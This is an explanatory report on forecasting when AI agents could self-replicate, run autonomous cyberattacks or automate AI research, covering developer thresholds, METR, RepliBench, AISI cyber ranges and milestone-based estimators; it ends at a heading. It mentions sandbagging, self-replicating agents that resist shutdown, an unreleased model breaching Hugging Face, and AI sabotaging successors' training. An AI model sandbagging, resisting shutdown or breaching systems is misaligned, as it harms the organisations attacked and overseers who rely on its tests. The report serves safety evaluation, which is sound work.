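# Forecasting dangerous autonomous AI capabilities from agent evaluations

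## What is being forecast, and how a test result becomes a date

Forecasting dangerous autonomous AI capabilities means estimating when AI systems will be able to carry out a whole activity that could cause severe harm without human help. Researchers give current systems realistic, multi-step tasks, measure how often they succeed, and use the results to predict what future systems will be able to do. Much of the demand for these forecasts comes from the safety policies that AI developers began to publish in 2023, in which a company names in advance the capabilities that would require it to protect a model more strongly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with such a policy. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on these policies, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s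 RSP v3.0*, a commentary from a research centre on AI governance.

The systems under test are agents, which are language models run in a loop with tools so that they can take many steps towards a goal. A language model alone takes in text and produces text. Engineers surround it with software, called the scaffold, which looks for commands in the model's output, runs them (on a command line or in a web browser, for example), adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on steps, time or money. An agent set to break into a practice server might list the files, read one, try a password it found there, get an error and look elsewhere, without a person choosing any of those steps. The same model often does much better in one scaffold than in another, so a test result measures the model and scaffold together.

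A capability evaluation tests what a system can do when it tries, rather than what it tends to do. Testers assemble a task suite, a fixed set of tasks with scoring rules, then run the agent several times on each task and record how often it succeeds. On long tasks they may also score intermediate steps, called milestones. A low score means little unless the testers have also worked at elicitation, the use of prompts, tools, training and repeated attempts to bring out a model's full ability. In October 2024, reviewing its first year of testing under its own policy, Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques such as best-of-N, in which testers run a task N times and keep the best attempt.

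### Three activities and their thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance by a developer or government, at which stronger safeguards become mandatory or at least advisable. Most forecasts from agent evaluations concern self-replication, autonomous cyber operations or the automation of AI research. The companies' texts differ considerably on all three, which matters because forecasters need a definite event to predict.

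Self-replication here means that an agent copies itself to computers outside its developer's control and obtains the money or computing power to keep running there. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the fullest definition. It describes a model that can keep itself running, copy itself, "resist shutdown", gather what it needs to sustain and expand its operations, and commit crimes that together amount to severe harm. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The definition covers only agents that can do all this without the abilities OpenAI tracks under other headings, so an agent that spread by advanced hacking would seem to fall under cybersecurity instead.

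OpenAI sets no threshold for self-replication. It treats the subject as a "research category" because, it says, its account of how self-replication would cause harm is not mature enough. OpenAI fully tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

Anthropic originally had a threshold for self-replication but dropped it. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that the original 2023 policy treated "autonomous replication and adaption" as a trigger for stricter safeguards. In October 2024 the company turned the trigger into a checkpoint for further testing, because it had concluded that the abilities it first had in mind did not warrant the stricter standard. In the current version, 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, the table of thresholds has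 no row for self-replication. The nearest row covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, with wide access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge, such that they could plausibly carry out sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to apply first inside AI companies, where a system might interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. An agent could do that without copying itself. Neither company has a self-replication threshold in force, so anyone who forecasts self-replication has to define one.

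For cyber operations, OpenAI has two levels. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to attacks at scale by automating either whole operations "against reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. A model with tools reaches Critical if it can either find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's maker does not know about) "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or devise and execute new attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets, "given only a high level desired goal". The wording here comes from version 2 of the framework, of April 2025. OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*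 announced that the company's Astra model had reached Critical, and summarized that level as the ability to find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Anthropic's table has no row for cyber operations.

Both companies do have a threshold for the automation of AI research. Anthropic's row covers AI systems that fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself, though for now it tests only for AI. A model can meet the threshold in either of two ways. One is that Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than about five times the cost. The other is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, which Anthropic spells out as follows:

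- The company observes or expects AI capabilities in aggregate to advance at double the normal rate. The comparison is both with the rate it would otherwise expect and with the fastest rate it has seen, over at least three generations of models, without significant help from AI.
- It is plausible that the automation of research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power, so that a continued trend would probably bring still greater acceleration.

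Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding condition. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and a threefold gain in the efficiency of algorithms, or 3 × 3 = 9 times the "effective" scale. At double the rate, two such years fit into one, and the gain is 9 × 9 = 81 times. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this, since twice the input need not give twice the progress. In July 2026 Anthropic also specified that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes, and conceded that the definition "has proven difficult to operationalize".

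A model reaches OpenAI's High level for self-improvement if its effect is equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with their position in 2024. The Critical level is fully automated AI research. Its leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", and its lagging indicator is a generational improvement, such as from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

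*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the lagging indicator comes too late. It correctly calculates that seven months at five times the old pace equals 35 months of progress at the old pace, so about three years' worth would accumulate before anyone declared the threshold crossed. The leading indicator could in principle give an earlier signal, but OpenAI has not set a test for a superhuman research scientist. The post also objects that "generational improvement" has no operational definition, and this objection seems hard to answer.

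Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, instead bases its *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) on Critical Capability Levels, the levels at which a model without additional mitigations could pose severe risks. The new version adds "tracked capability levels" in certain domains. It also puts misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend) and machine-learning research in a single risk domain, as an outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, notes. The review's main reservation is that the framework still leaves the judgements to the company, with little outside accountability. Anthropic also connects misalignment with automated research, for which it recommends that a developer show, with very strong evidence, that its models have not acquired dangerous goals in training.

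These texts pose two different forecasting problems. OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe work that a tester can give an agent, at least in simplified form. Anthropic's acceleration clause concerns the speed of AI progress as a whole, which no test of a single agent can show. The clause also allows Anthropic to act on what it expects, so a forecast is already part of the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared the threshold met on the basis of such a forecast on 10 November 2026.

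### Why a date is useful

Companies need forecasts as well as tests because they can't put every safeguard in place on the day a test comes back positive. For automated research, Anthropic recommends security strong enough to withstand well-resourced attackers, roughly the level that the think tank RAND calls SL4. Anthropic itself plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and have AI systems search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models.

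One much smaller item took about seven and a half months. In February 2026 Anthropic set out to develop an internal method for finding jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards. The method had to match everything that the hundreds of outside participants in its bug bounty could find against its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives the completion date as 6 October, ahead of schedule.

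OpenAI built the need for lead time into its thresholds. It says it has a High level for self-improvement because large investments in safety research, operations and security must be in place by the time a model reaches Critical, so it must make real progress on them well before then. Under version 2 of the framework, OpenAI halts further development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

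Safety measures held up work at OpenAI and Anthropic in the second half of 2026, after an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had to bring its training runs up to new requirements, and however long that took, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads", Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. The company also rebuilt its internal research systems to cut whole computing clusters off from the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes pausing training and holding back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when the company needed more time to meet its standards. Anthropic imposed a six-week delay on developing new models, to be reviewed in January, and moved dozens of employees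 to safety work, with more than a hundred others to follow, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*.

It can also be hard to judge whether the present model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the judgement was more subjective than it would have liked. Later that year, it warned investors that AI-assisted research might speed up model development beyond its ability to build and test safeguards, and that it had not always noticed such speed-ups promptly, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which cites a TechCrunch report.

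For planning, the early end of a forecast's distribution matters more than its middle, and a single best-guess date leaves it out. Suppose that a security programme takes nine months and that a model has a 20 per cent chance of crossing the threshold within that time. A company that starts the programme today then has a one in five chance of finishing too late, even if the most likely crossing date is three years away.

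### Five steps from score to date

Turning an agent's success rate into a forecast such as "a 20 per cent chance within nine months" requires five inferences. Some forecasters combine two of them or settle one by judgement, but every such forecast depends on all five.

1. Measure success on tasks. Testers run the agent repeatedly and record, for instance, six successes in ten attempts. The rate may understate what the model can do, because the elicitation was weak or because the model performs differently under test than in real conditions, which OpenAI calls sandbagging.

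2. Place the tasks on a scale of difficulty. A score of 60 per cent says something only about one suite, whereas a common scale makes it possible to compare suites and models. The scale might be the working time that a skilled human needs, which is the basis of the time horizon, or a single index computed from many benchmarks. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations as the basis for thresholds that all companies would share. An agent's ability is then the difficulty at which it succeeds with some stated probability, often one half. A scale that sorts ordinary tasks well may leave out whatever makes the dangerous activity hard.

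3. Estimate how ability grows. The forecaster plots successive models by release date, fits a curve and extends it, perhaps with an allowance for changes in computing power or investment. The pace may change after the last data point, not least because the automation of AI research would itself alter it.

4. Decide what level on the scale equals the threshold. None of the Anthropic and OpenAI wordings above contains a number on any such scale, so someone has to choose one. Anthropic's early tests of autonomy used tasks that take an expert two to eight hours; the LessWrong post on OpenAI's red line would have companies halt when the 50 per cent time horizon, as METR measures it, passes two months. The chosen level may simply be wrong, and better measurements of present agents would not reveal it.

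5. Turn all this into a probability distribution over dates. The forecaster gives each uncertain quantity a range, draws values from the ranges many thousands of times, works out a date for each draw and counts how many fall in each month. The distribution will be too narrow if the ranges omit ways in which the whole method could fail.

Suppose ability is measured on a scale where the best agent's ability doubles at a steady rate. The wait until the threshold is reached is then d × log₂(L/A), where d is the doubling time, L is the level that stands for the threshold, and A is the ability of the best present agent. As a hypothetical example, if the threshold is 32 times present ability, or five doublings, and the doubling time is four months, the wait is 20 months. If the doubling time could be anywhere from four to seven months, and the threshold anywhere from 8 to 128 times present ability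 (three to seven doublings), the wait could be anywhere from 12 to 49 months. The range narrows to 12 to 28 months if the doubling time is fixed at four months, and to 20 to 35 months if the threshold is instead fixed at 32 times present ability.

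## Direct tests of the skills that dangerous autonomy requires

Testers list the skills an agent would need to copy itself across the internet or attack a working company, such as earning money, renting a server or getting hold of a password. They then build a contained task for each skill, because they can't let the agent attempt the whole activity for real. Testing the skills separately also lets them measure differences between weak agents. An agent with most of the required skills and an agent with almost none may both fail at the whole activity, but they will score differently on the separate tasks.

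Failure on such tests is more informative than success. If an activity requires a skill that an agent clearly lacks, the agent can't carry out the activity. But an agent that passes every test might still fail at the activity, because the testers overlooked a required skill, the test tasks were easier than the real ones, or the agent can't combine the skills.

### Twelve tasks from 2023

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues at METR took this approach in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). They tested for "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning that an agent could, on its own, make money, buy computing power, install and improve itself on new machines, and notice when a strategy had failed and switch to another. They left out theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) because they wanted the test to be useful even if someone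 had already leaked or stolen the weights.

The testers picked twelve tasks that they thought were easier than replication. They were fairly confident that any agent able to replicate under messy real-world conditions could do most or all of the twelve, so widespread failure would be good evidence that an agent couldn't replicate. They also wanted the tasks to present different obstacles. Agents at the time often failed to open accounts with web services, for example. If every task had begun with that step, scores would have stayed at zero until agents learned to do it, then jumped. For most tasks, the testers therefore gave the agent the account details.

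Three of the four agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, one of them on a pre-release version, and the fourth ran on Anthropic's Claude 1.3. One GPT-4 agent had a minimal scaffold that let it reason and run commands. The rest could also browse the web and delegate subtasks to fresh copies of the model. Each agent tried each task once, for 48 runs in all. A person monitored the runs, stepped in before risky actions affected the outside world, and overrode the model when it refused to continue, because the runs were meant to test capability.

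Nine of the 48 runs succeeded. All four agents found a password in a file system. Two made a phone call through an online service, two looked up an election figure on Wikipedia, and one listed the ten most-read stories on the BBC's site. No agent finished any of the other eight tasks:

- create a Bitcoin wallet
- count the dogs in a picture
- find two recent hires at a company and their email addresses
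- set up a language model on a rented server
- write a new language-model agent
- make the agent restart automatically after a crash
- obtain a student's university password by phishing (the student had agreed to take part)
- retrain a small model to handle longer texts

On the phishing task, one GPT-4 agent took more than a hundred actions, many of them sensible, across more than a dozen subtasks, but it failed. It researched a different person with the target's name, made an unconvincing copy of the university's login page, and ended up repeatedly clicking the wrong thing on a web-hosting company's site. Under the scoring rules, the unconvincing login page alone would have ruled out full success.

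Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from able to replicate. But they wrote that, without additional tests partway through training, their tests did not provide good assurance that the "next generation" of models would also fall short. They gave a hundredfold increase in effective computing power as an example of a next generation. Their reasons for doubt were that scaffolds were still crude and might improve quickly, that additional training could make the existing models much better agents, and that they knew of no evidence that scores on this kind of test rise smoothly as models grow.

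Additional training may have improved the agents' performance. The released version of GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than the pre-release version, although OpenAI had trained it further for helpfulness and harmlessness, not for anything like replication. This evidence is weak because each agent had only one try per task and the pre-release model also had a shorter context window. The twelve tasks established fairly well what agents could do in early 2023, but they provided almost no basis for predicting when agents would be able to replicate.

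### RepliBench

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has since built a larger set of tests for self-replication called RepliBench. It has 20 evaluations. AISI divides self-replication into obtaining the model's weights, obtaining computing power, replicating onto the new computers, and persisting there. Individual tasks include passing the identity checks of financial services and buying computing power from a cloud provider. (Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a similar ability under the name of self-proliferation.)

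AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, while two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time by summer 2025. AISI normally runs each task ten times per model and averages the success rates.

For self-replication, the average matters less than how performance differed between stages. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models did well at simplified versions of the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, but struggled with the later ones, replicating onto the new computers and keeping access to them. AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions, where an agent would have to complete several such actions in sequence undetected. It had also seen no evidence of models trying to replicate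 spontaneously.

A score of 60 per cent doesn't mean that an agent has a 60 per cent chance of replicating, or that it is 60 per cent of the way there. A straight line through AISI's two figures would reach 100 per cent sometime in 2027, but this would only forecast when agents finish these 11 evaluations. Even that forecast would be shaky, because success rates often rise slowly, then fast, then slowly again near the top. The figures are also more than a year old, and AISI has since recorded very large gains in a related field.

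### From separate skills to whole attacks

For network attacks, AISI does test something close to the whole activity, in simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range has nine "flags", pieces of text that an agent can only find by completing a stage of the attack. AISI reported how models did on the first three, each taken in isolation. In 2025, models increasingly managed the easiest of the three, but their success rate on the other two remained low.

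The best-known range is The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network. It has 32 steps, spread over four subnetworks and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The agent has to move from machine to machine and finally take sensitive data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses AISI's data, groups the 32 steps into nine milestones and measures progress by the milestones an agent reaches. An agent may use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

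In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of AISI's two cyber ranges from start to finish. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model was the first to complete the other range, Cooling Tower. In December, AISI published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy.

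| Range | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | never finished; 16 of 32 steps on average |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | finished 3 of 10 attempts; 22 steps on average |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | finished 6 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | finished 3 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | finished 3 of 10 attempts |
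| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | never finished |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | finished all 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | finished all 12 runs |

With only ten attempts, the newer version of Mythos Preview could lead the older one by three or more successes on The Last Ones about one time in eight, even if the two were equally good at it. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, makes a real improvement more likely. AISI concluded that capabilities can jump without the release of a new model.

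Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Zero Energy has stronger controls than The Last Ones and, unlike AISI's earlier ranges, no route that the designers deliberately left open. The agents' only objective was to gain administrative control of the research part of the network, and they received no passwords.

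GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports only the fastest run, which took just over five hours. An unrelated infrastructure problem ended GPT-6 Astra's missing twelfth run early, as Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Twelve successes out of twelve are statistically compatible with a true success rate of a little under 80 per cent, but the contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be luck.

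AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," said Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive.

### The weakest link

An average score across the necessary steps of an activity can mislead, because an agent that fails any one step fails the whole activity. If there are four steps, and an agent always succeeds at three and never at the fourth, its average score is 75 per cent but it has no chance of completing the activity. If its successor also succeeds at the fourth step nine times in ten, the average rises to 97.5 per cent, which looks like steady progress, but the chance of completing the activity rises from zero to 90 per cent.

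RepliBench scores might rise without bringing self-replication any closer, if agents get better at acquiring money and servers but still can't keep a copy of themselves running. A gain in that last skill could change this within one generation of models. A forecaster would therefore do better to track the weakest component, and whether it is improving at all, than the average.

Sudden changes can also happen without any single hard step. If the steps are independent and equally difficult, the chance of finishing is pⁿ, where p is the chance of success at each step and n is the number of steps. With 32 steps, an agent that succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time finishes about 3 per cent of its attempts. At 95 per cent per step it finishes 19 per cent, and at 99 per cent it finishes 72 per cent. On this crude model, an agent going from three completions in ten to six in ten on The Last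 Ones has improved from 96.3 to 98.4 per cent per step, a difference that a tester looking at any one step would hardly notice.

Real attacks don't follow the formula exactly. An agent that fails at a step can often try again or find another way, which makes the whole attack easier than the formula implies. Several steps may also fail for the same reason. For example, an agent that tends to get stuck in loops will get stuck at many steps, and fixing that fault improves them all. But an early mistake may do its damage only much later, and no test of a single step measures the skill of keeping track of a long operation. *CyScenarioBench*, a benchmark of whole attack scenarios from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security, addresses this last problem. Irregular finds that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or recover from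 their own errors. It concludes that tests of single tasks underestimate the risk, but this finding seems to suggest the opposite, because such tests make agents look more capable of whole attacks than they are.

AISI's results fit this picture reasonably well. The Decoder reported that every leading model had fully solved AISI's basic isolated tasks by February 2026. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. On harder isolated tasks, its lead over OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was moderate, at 68.6 per cent to 52.4 per cent, but it finished The Last Ones three times in ten, while GPT-5.4 never did. The newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded every time on the six longest isolated tasks in AISI's suite, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours, but still failed four attempts in ten on The Last Ones and seven in ten on Cooling Tower.

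There may also be a bottleneck within The Last Ones. The earlier version of Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps over ten attempts. Three attempts completed all 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Claude Opus 4.6's 16. This would make sense if most attempts got stuck at much the same obstacles as Opus 4.6 and the few that got past them finished, but averages alone can't establish where each attempt stopped.

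AISI's observations on Zero Energy suggest what the missing component might have been. The Astra models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges, but those had routes planted in them, so earlier models may not have needed to do original research. Zero Energy did require it, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed there on every attempt. That is better evidence that the ability is new, though not proof, because the failures could have had other causes.

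An important exception to this argument is that one agent doesn't always have to supply every link. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a test in which one AI model saved time and money by building on the progress a different model had already made on the same target. A person could help in the same way, but the activity would then no longer be fully autonomous. An agent that runs on an open-weight model can also skip a whole component of self-replication, because anyone can download the model's weights. Open-weight models aren't far behind closed ones. On The Last Ones, AISI found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released less than seven months earlier, though another open-weight model, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, did worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5.

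### What simulated targets leave out

An agent that completes a whole chain has completed only the steps the testers included. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower are small networks without defenders, and the agent starts with access that a real attacker would first have to gain. These ranges therefore don't test whether the agent can avoid detection, which a real attacker must do at every step. If each of 32 steps carried a 5 per cent chance of alerting someone, an otherwise perfect agent would get through unnoticed only 19 per cent of the time. RAND warned that agents might soon exhaust both ranges made of passive, vulnerable systems and the short hacking puzzles that many tests rely on, and called for environments with active defenders.

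This criticism applies less to Zero Energy, whose machines ran automated protection, though no human or AI team responded to alarms. AISI switched off a Windows security feature that didn't work well with the simulation, and the software had only the security updates available before September 2026. The developer's usual safeguards against cyberattacks were also off.

AISI meant the models to reach protected internal systems only after breaking into the machines exposed to the outside, but a misconfigured router let them reach those systems from the start. Zero Energy therefore did not test whether models can break in from outside, which could be the step they are worst at. AISI plans to fix the fault and test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

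Simulation can also make an attack harder than it would be in practice. Zero Energy had no users to deceive and none of the neglected old systems that accumulate in real organizations. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the range may be more secure than many live networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization or that a model could evade a capable security team. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the agent might improve them. Both can be right, because AISI is describing the models' ability on a range like this one, while Haigh is describing networks with defenders.

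Testers can replace some simulated steps with real ones. Irregular gives agents widely used software to examine, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited several previously unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, including one in a widely deployed database system. The worry that agents only succeed against artificial targets is now much weaker, at least for finding flaws. This result bears directly on OpenAI's Critical level for cyber operations, because finding and exploiting such flaws is one of the two ways to reach it. A handful of discoveries falls short of reliable success across many critical systems, but the difference is mainly in scale and severity.

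There is no equivalent test for self-replication yet. AISI describes the gains on RepliBench as confined to "controlled, simplified environments", and it has not published a range in which an agent must obtain money, rent computers, install itself on them and stay there in a single run. Until someone builds one, forecasters have to guess how the separate scores combine. Results from The Last Ones and Zero Energy suggest that the combined result can stay at zero for a long time and then rise within months.

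## Estimating success on tasks that no agent has yet completed

Suppose an agent fails a task in all of 100 independent runs. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5 per cent when p is 2.95 per cent, so the testers can rule out success rates above roughly 3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but not lower ones. If all n runs fail and n is large, this upper bound is about 3/n. AISI usually does ten runs, and if all ten fail, the bound is 26 per cent.

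Whether a 3 per cent bound is reassuring depends on how many attempts a real actor could make. If the true success rate is 1 in 1,000, there is about a 90 per cent chance that all 100 of a tester's runs will fail, but someone who makes 3,000 attempts has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. To bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 failures in a row. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $429, and at that price 30,000 runs would cost nearly $13 million for one model on one task.

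### Milestones and measured help

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed estimates that take less compute in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They first ran the whole task several times. If the agent never succeeded, they estimated its success rate from milestones within the task.

The milestone method assumes that an agent can solve the task only by completing every milestone in a fixed order. The chance of solving task T is then a product of conditional probabilities:

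P(T) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ given M₁) × … × P(Mₙ given Mₙ₋₁)

To measure the later terms, the testers use a human-written "golden" solution to start the agent as if it had already completed the earlier milestones. For example, their task of setting up a Bitcoin wallet has three milestones: download the software, create the wallet, and generate an address.

Testing each milestone separately yields more information from the same amount of computing. *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, a forum post, gives the example of a task with two milestones, each of which an agent passes one time in 20, for an overall success rate of 1 in 400. In 100 complete runs, about 95 fail at the first milestone and so provide no data on the second, and the chance that no run succeeds is 78 per cent. A tester who instead makes 100 attempts at each milestone can expect about five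 successes on each. In simulations, the variance of the resulting estimate was 9.5 times lower than with complete runs.

If the agent made no progress on some milestone, Phuong and colleagues turned to a method called expert best-of-N. At each step the model proposes N possible actions, and the testers rank them by the probability that the model assigns to each. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first action that seems likely to make progress. If that is number i on the list, the testers record log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help. Help of b bits translates into a probability of 2⁻ᵇ, so the estimate for a run of k steps is:

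P(T) ≈ 1/(i₁(i₁ + 1)) × 1/(i₂(i₂ + 1)) × … × 1/(iₖ(iₖ + 1))

If the expert picks the first proposal, then the third, then the first again, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/2, or about 2 per cent. The weights 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on form a valid probability distribution because they add up to one over an endless list, but they are otherwise arbitrary and don't depend on how often the model would have taken the action.

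As a last resort, Phuong and colleagues calculated the probability that the model would produce the golden solution word for word. This estimate excludes every other solution, so the true success rate could be many orders of magnitude higher.

Phuong and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 1.0 models and found no evidence of strong dangerous capabilities, in self-proliferation or elsewhere, but flagged early warning signs. Though those models are long obsolete, the estimators remain relevant because testers still see agents fail repeatedly.

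### Checking the estimators against known success rates

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, checked both estimators on ten small tasks that agents sometimes completed, so they could measure the true success rates directly. The tasks involved running code, searching files and solving puzzles, and each had two to eight milestones. The agents used OpenAI's GPT-4o or the weaker GPT-3.5. For each task, the researchers made 100 complete runs and 100 attempts at each milestone. They usually started later milestones from the agent's own successful work on earlier ones, rather than from a golden solution.

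They graded the complete runs in two ways. Under strict grading, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted a correct answer to every milestone in the right order. The milestone method did well by this standard, estimating an average success rate of 44 per cent when the true average was 46 per cent. But someone worried about a dangerous task cares whether the agent can complete it by any route. When only the final answer counted, the true average was 58 per cent. The table compares the estimates with these rates, all in per cent.

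| Task | True rate, final answer only | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modify and rerun a script | 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Debug a program | 40 | 36.4 | 5.0 |
| Marathon pace problem | 25 | 17.6 | 0.0 |
| Collatz sequence scripts | 76 | 66.6 | 13.8 |
| Secret Santa puzzle | 48 | 31.7 | 1.7 |
| Scavenger hunt in folders | 79 | 39.2 | 0.4 |
| Food sales spreadsheet | 95 | 76.9 | 5.5 |
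| Fibonacci calculation | 29 | 24.8 | 1.7 |
| Freon volume problem | 91 | 55.6 | 0.2 |
| Repeated doubling | 96 | 95.2 | 0.4 |

Both methods underestimated the true success rate on all ten tasks, which is the more dangerous kind of error in a safety test. On seven of the tasks, the true rate was above the milestone method's confidence interval.

Most of the milestone estimates were off by less than a factor of two, which might be tolerable. The script task is more worrying because its estimate was 30 times too low and it is the only task with a low success rate. Three successes in 100 runs could come from a true rate as low as 0.6 per cent, but that is about six times the estimate. One task isn't enough to establish that the error grows as success gets rarer. But nobody has shown that the method works for rates of 1 in 10,000, and checking directly would take tens of thousands of runs.

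### Why milestones mislead

An agent can often solve a task without passing the milestones the testers expected. One agent in the experiment worked in marathons per hour where the testers expected kilometres per hour. Some agents guessed the output of a long program without running it. In another task, an agent that had failed earlier milestones could still pass a later one by guessing among 12 possible answers. The estimate leaves out these routes, although each adds to the true success rate.

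Network attacks probably offer more alternative routes than small puzzles do. If AISI had multiplied its estimate by a success rate for breaking into Zero Energy from outside, it would have counted an obstacle that the misconfigured router had removed. Phuong and colleagues had similar trouble with a task to build a computer worm, for which they found it hard to define any milestones. The method suits the Bitcoin wallet task much better, because it is hard to imagine another way to complete it.

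Golden solutions cause a separate error, even if there is only one route. Suppose that a task has five milestones and that fresh runs pass each of them half the time. Multiplying these rates gives an estimated success rate of 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. But the 50 per cent average could arise because half of all runs adopt a good approach at the start and pass each milestone 90 per cent of the time, while the other half adopt a bad approach and pass each 10 per cent of the time. In that case, a run that keeps its approach throughout completes the task with a probability of (0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵)/2, or about 30 per cent, nearly ten times the estimate.

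The estimate fails because starting afresh at each milestone discards the evidence from earlier successes about the agent's approach. Most runs that have passed one milestone use the good approach. If the testers continue from the agent's own successful work, with its notes and plans intact, they will measure success rates of 50, 82, 89, 90 and 90 per cent, and the product of these is the correct overall rate.

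Continuing from the agent's own work can also produce a wrong estimate. On the script task, only seven of 100 attempts passed the first milestone, all with poor-quality solutions that made the next milestone harder. The resulting estimate was 0.1 per cent, against a true rate of 1 per cent under strict grading. Starting from a golden solution instead gave an estimate of 4.3 per cent, about 40 times as high. Because that estimate is above the true rate, a milestone estimate isn't a dependable lower bound.

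### Why counting help in bits fails

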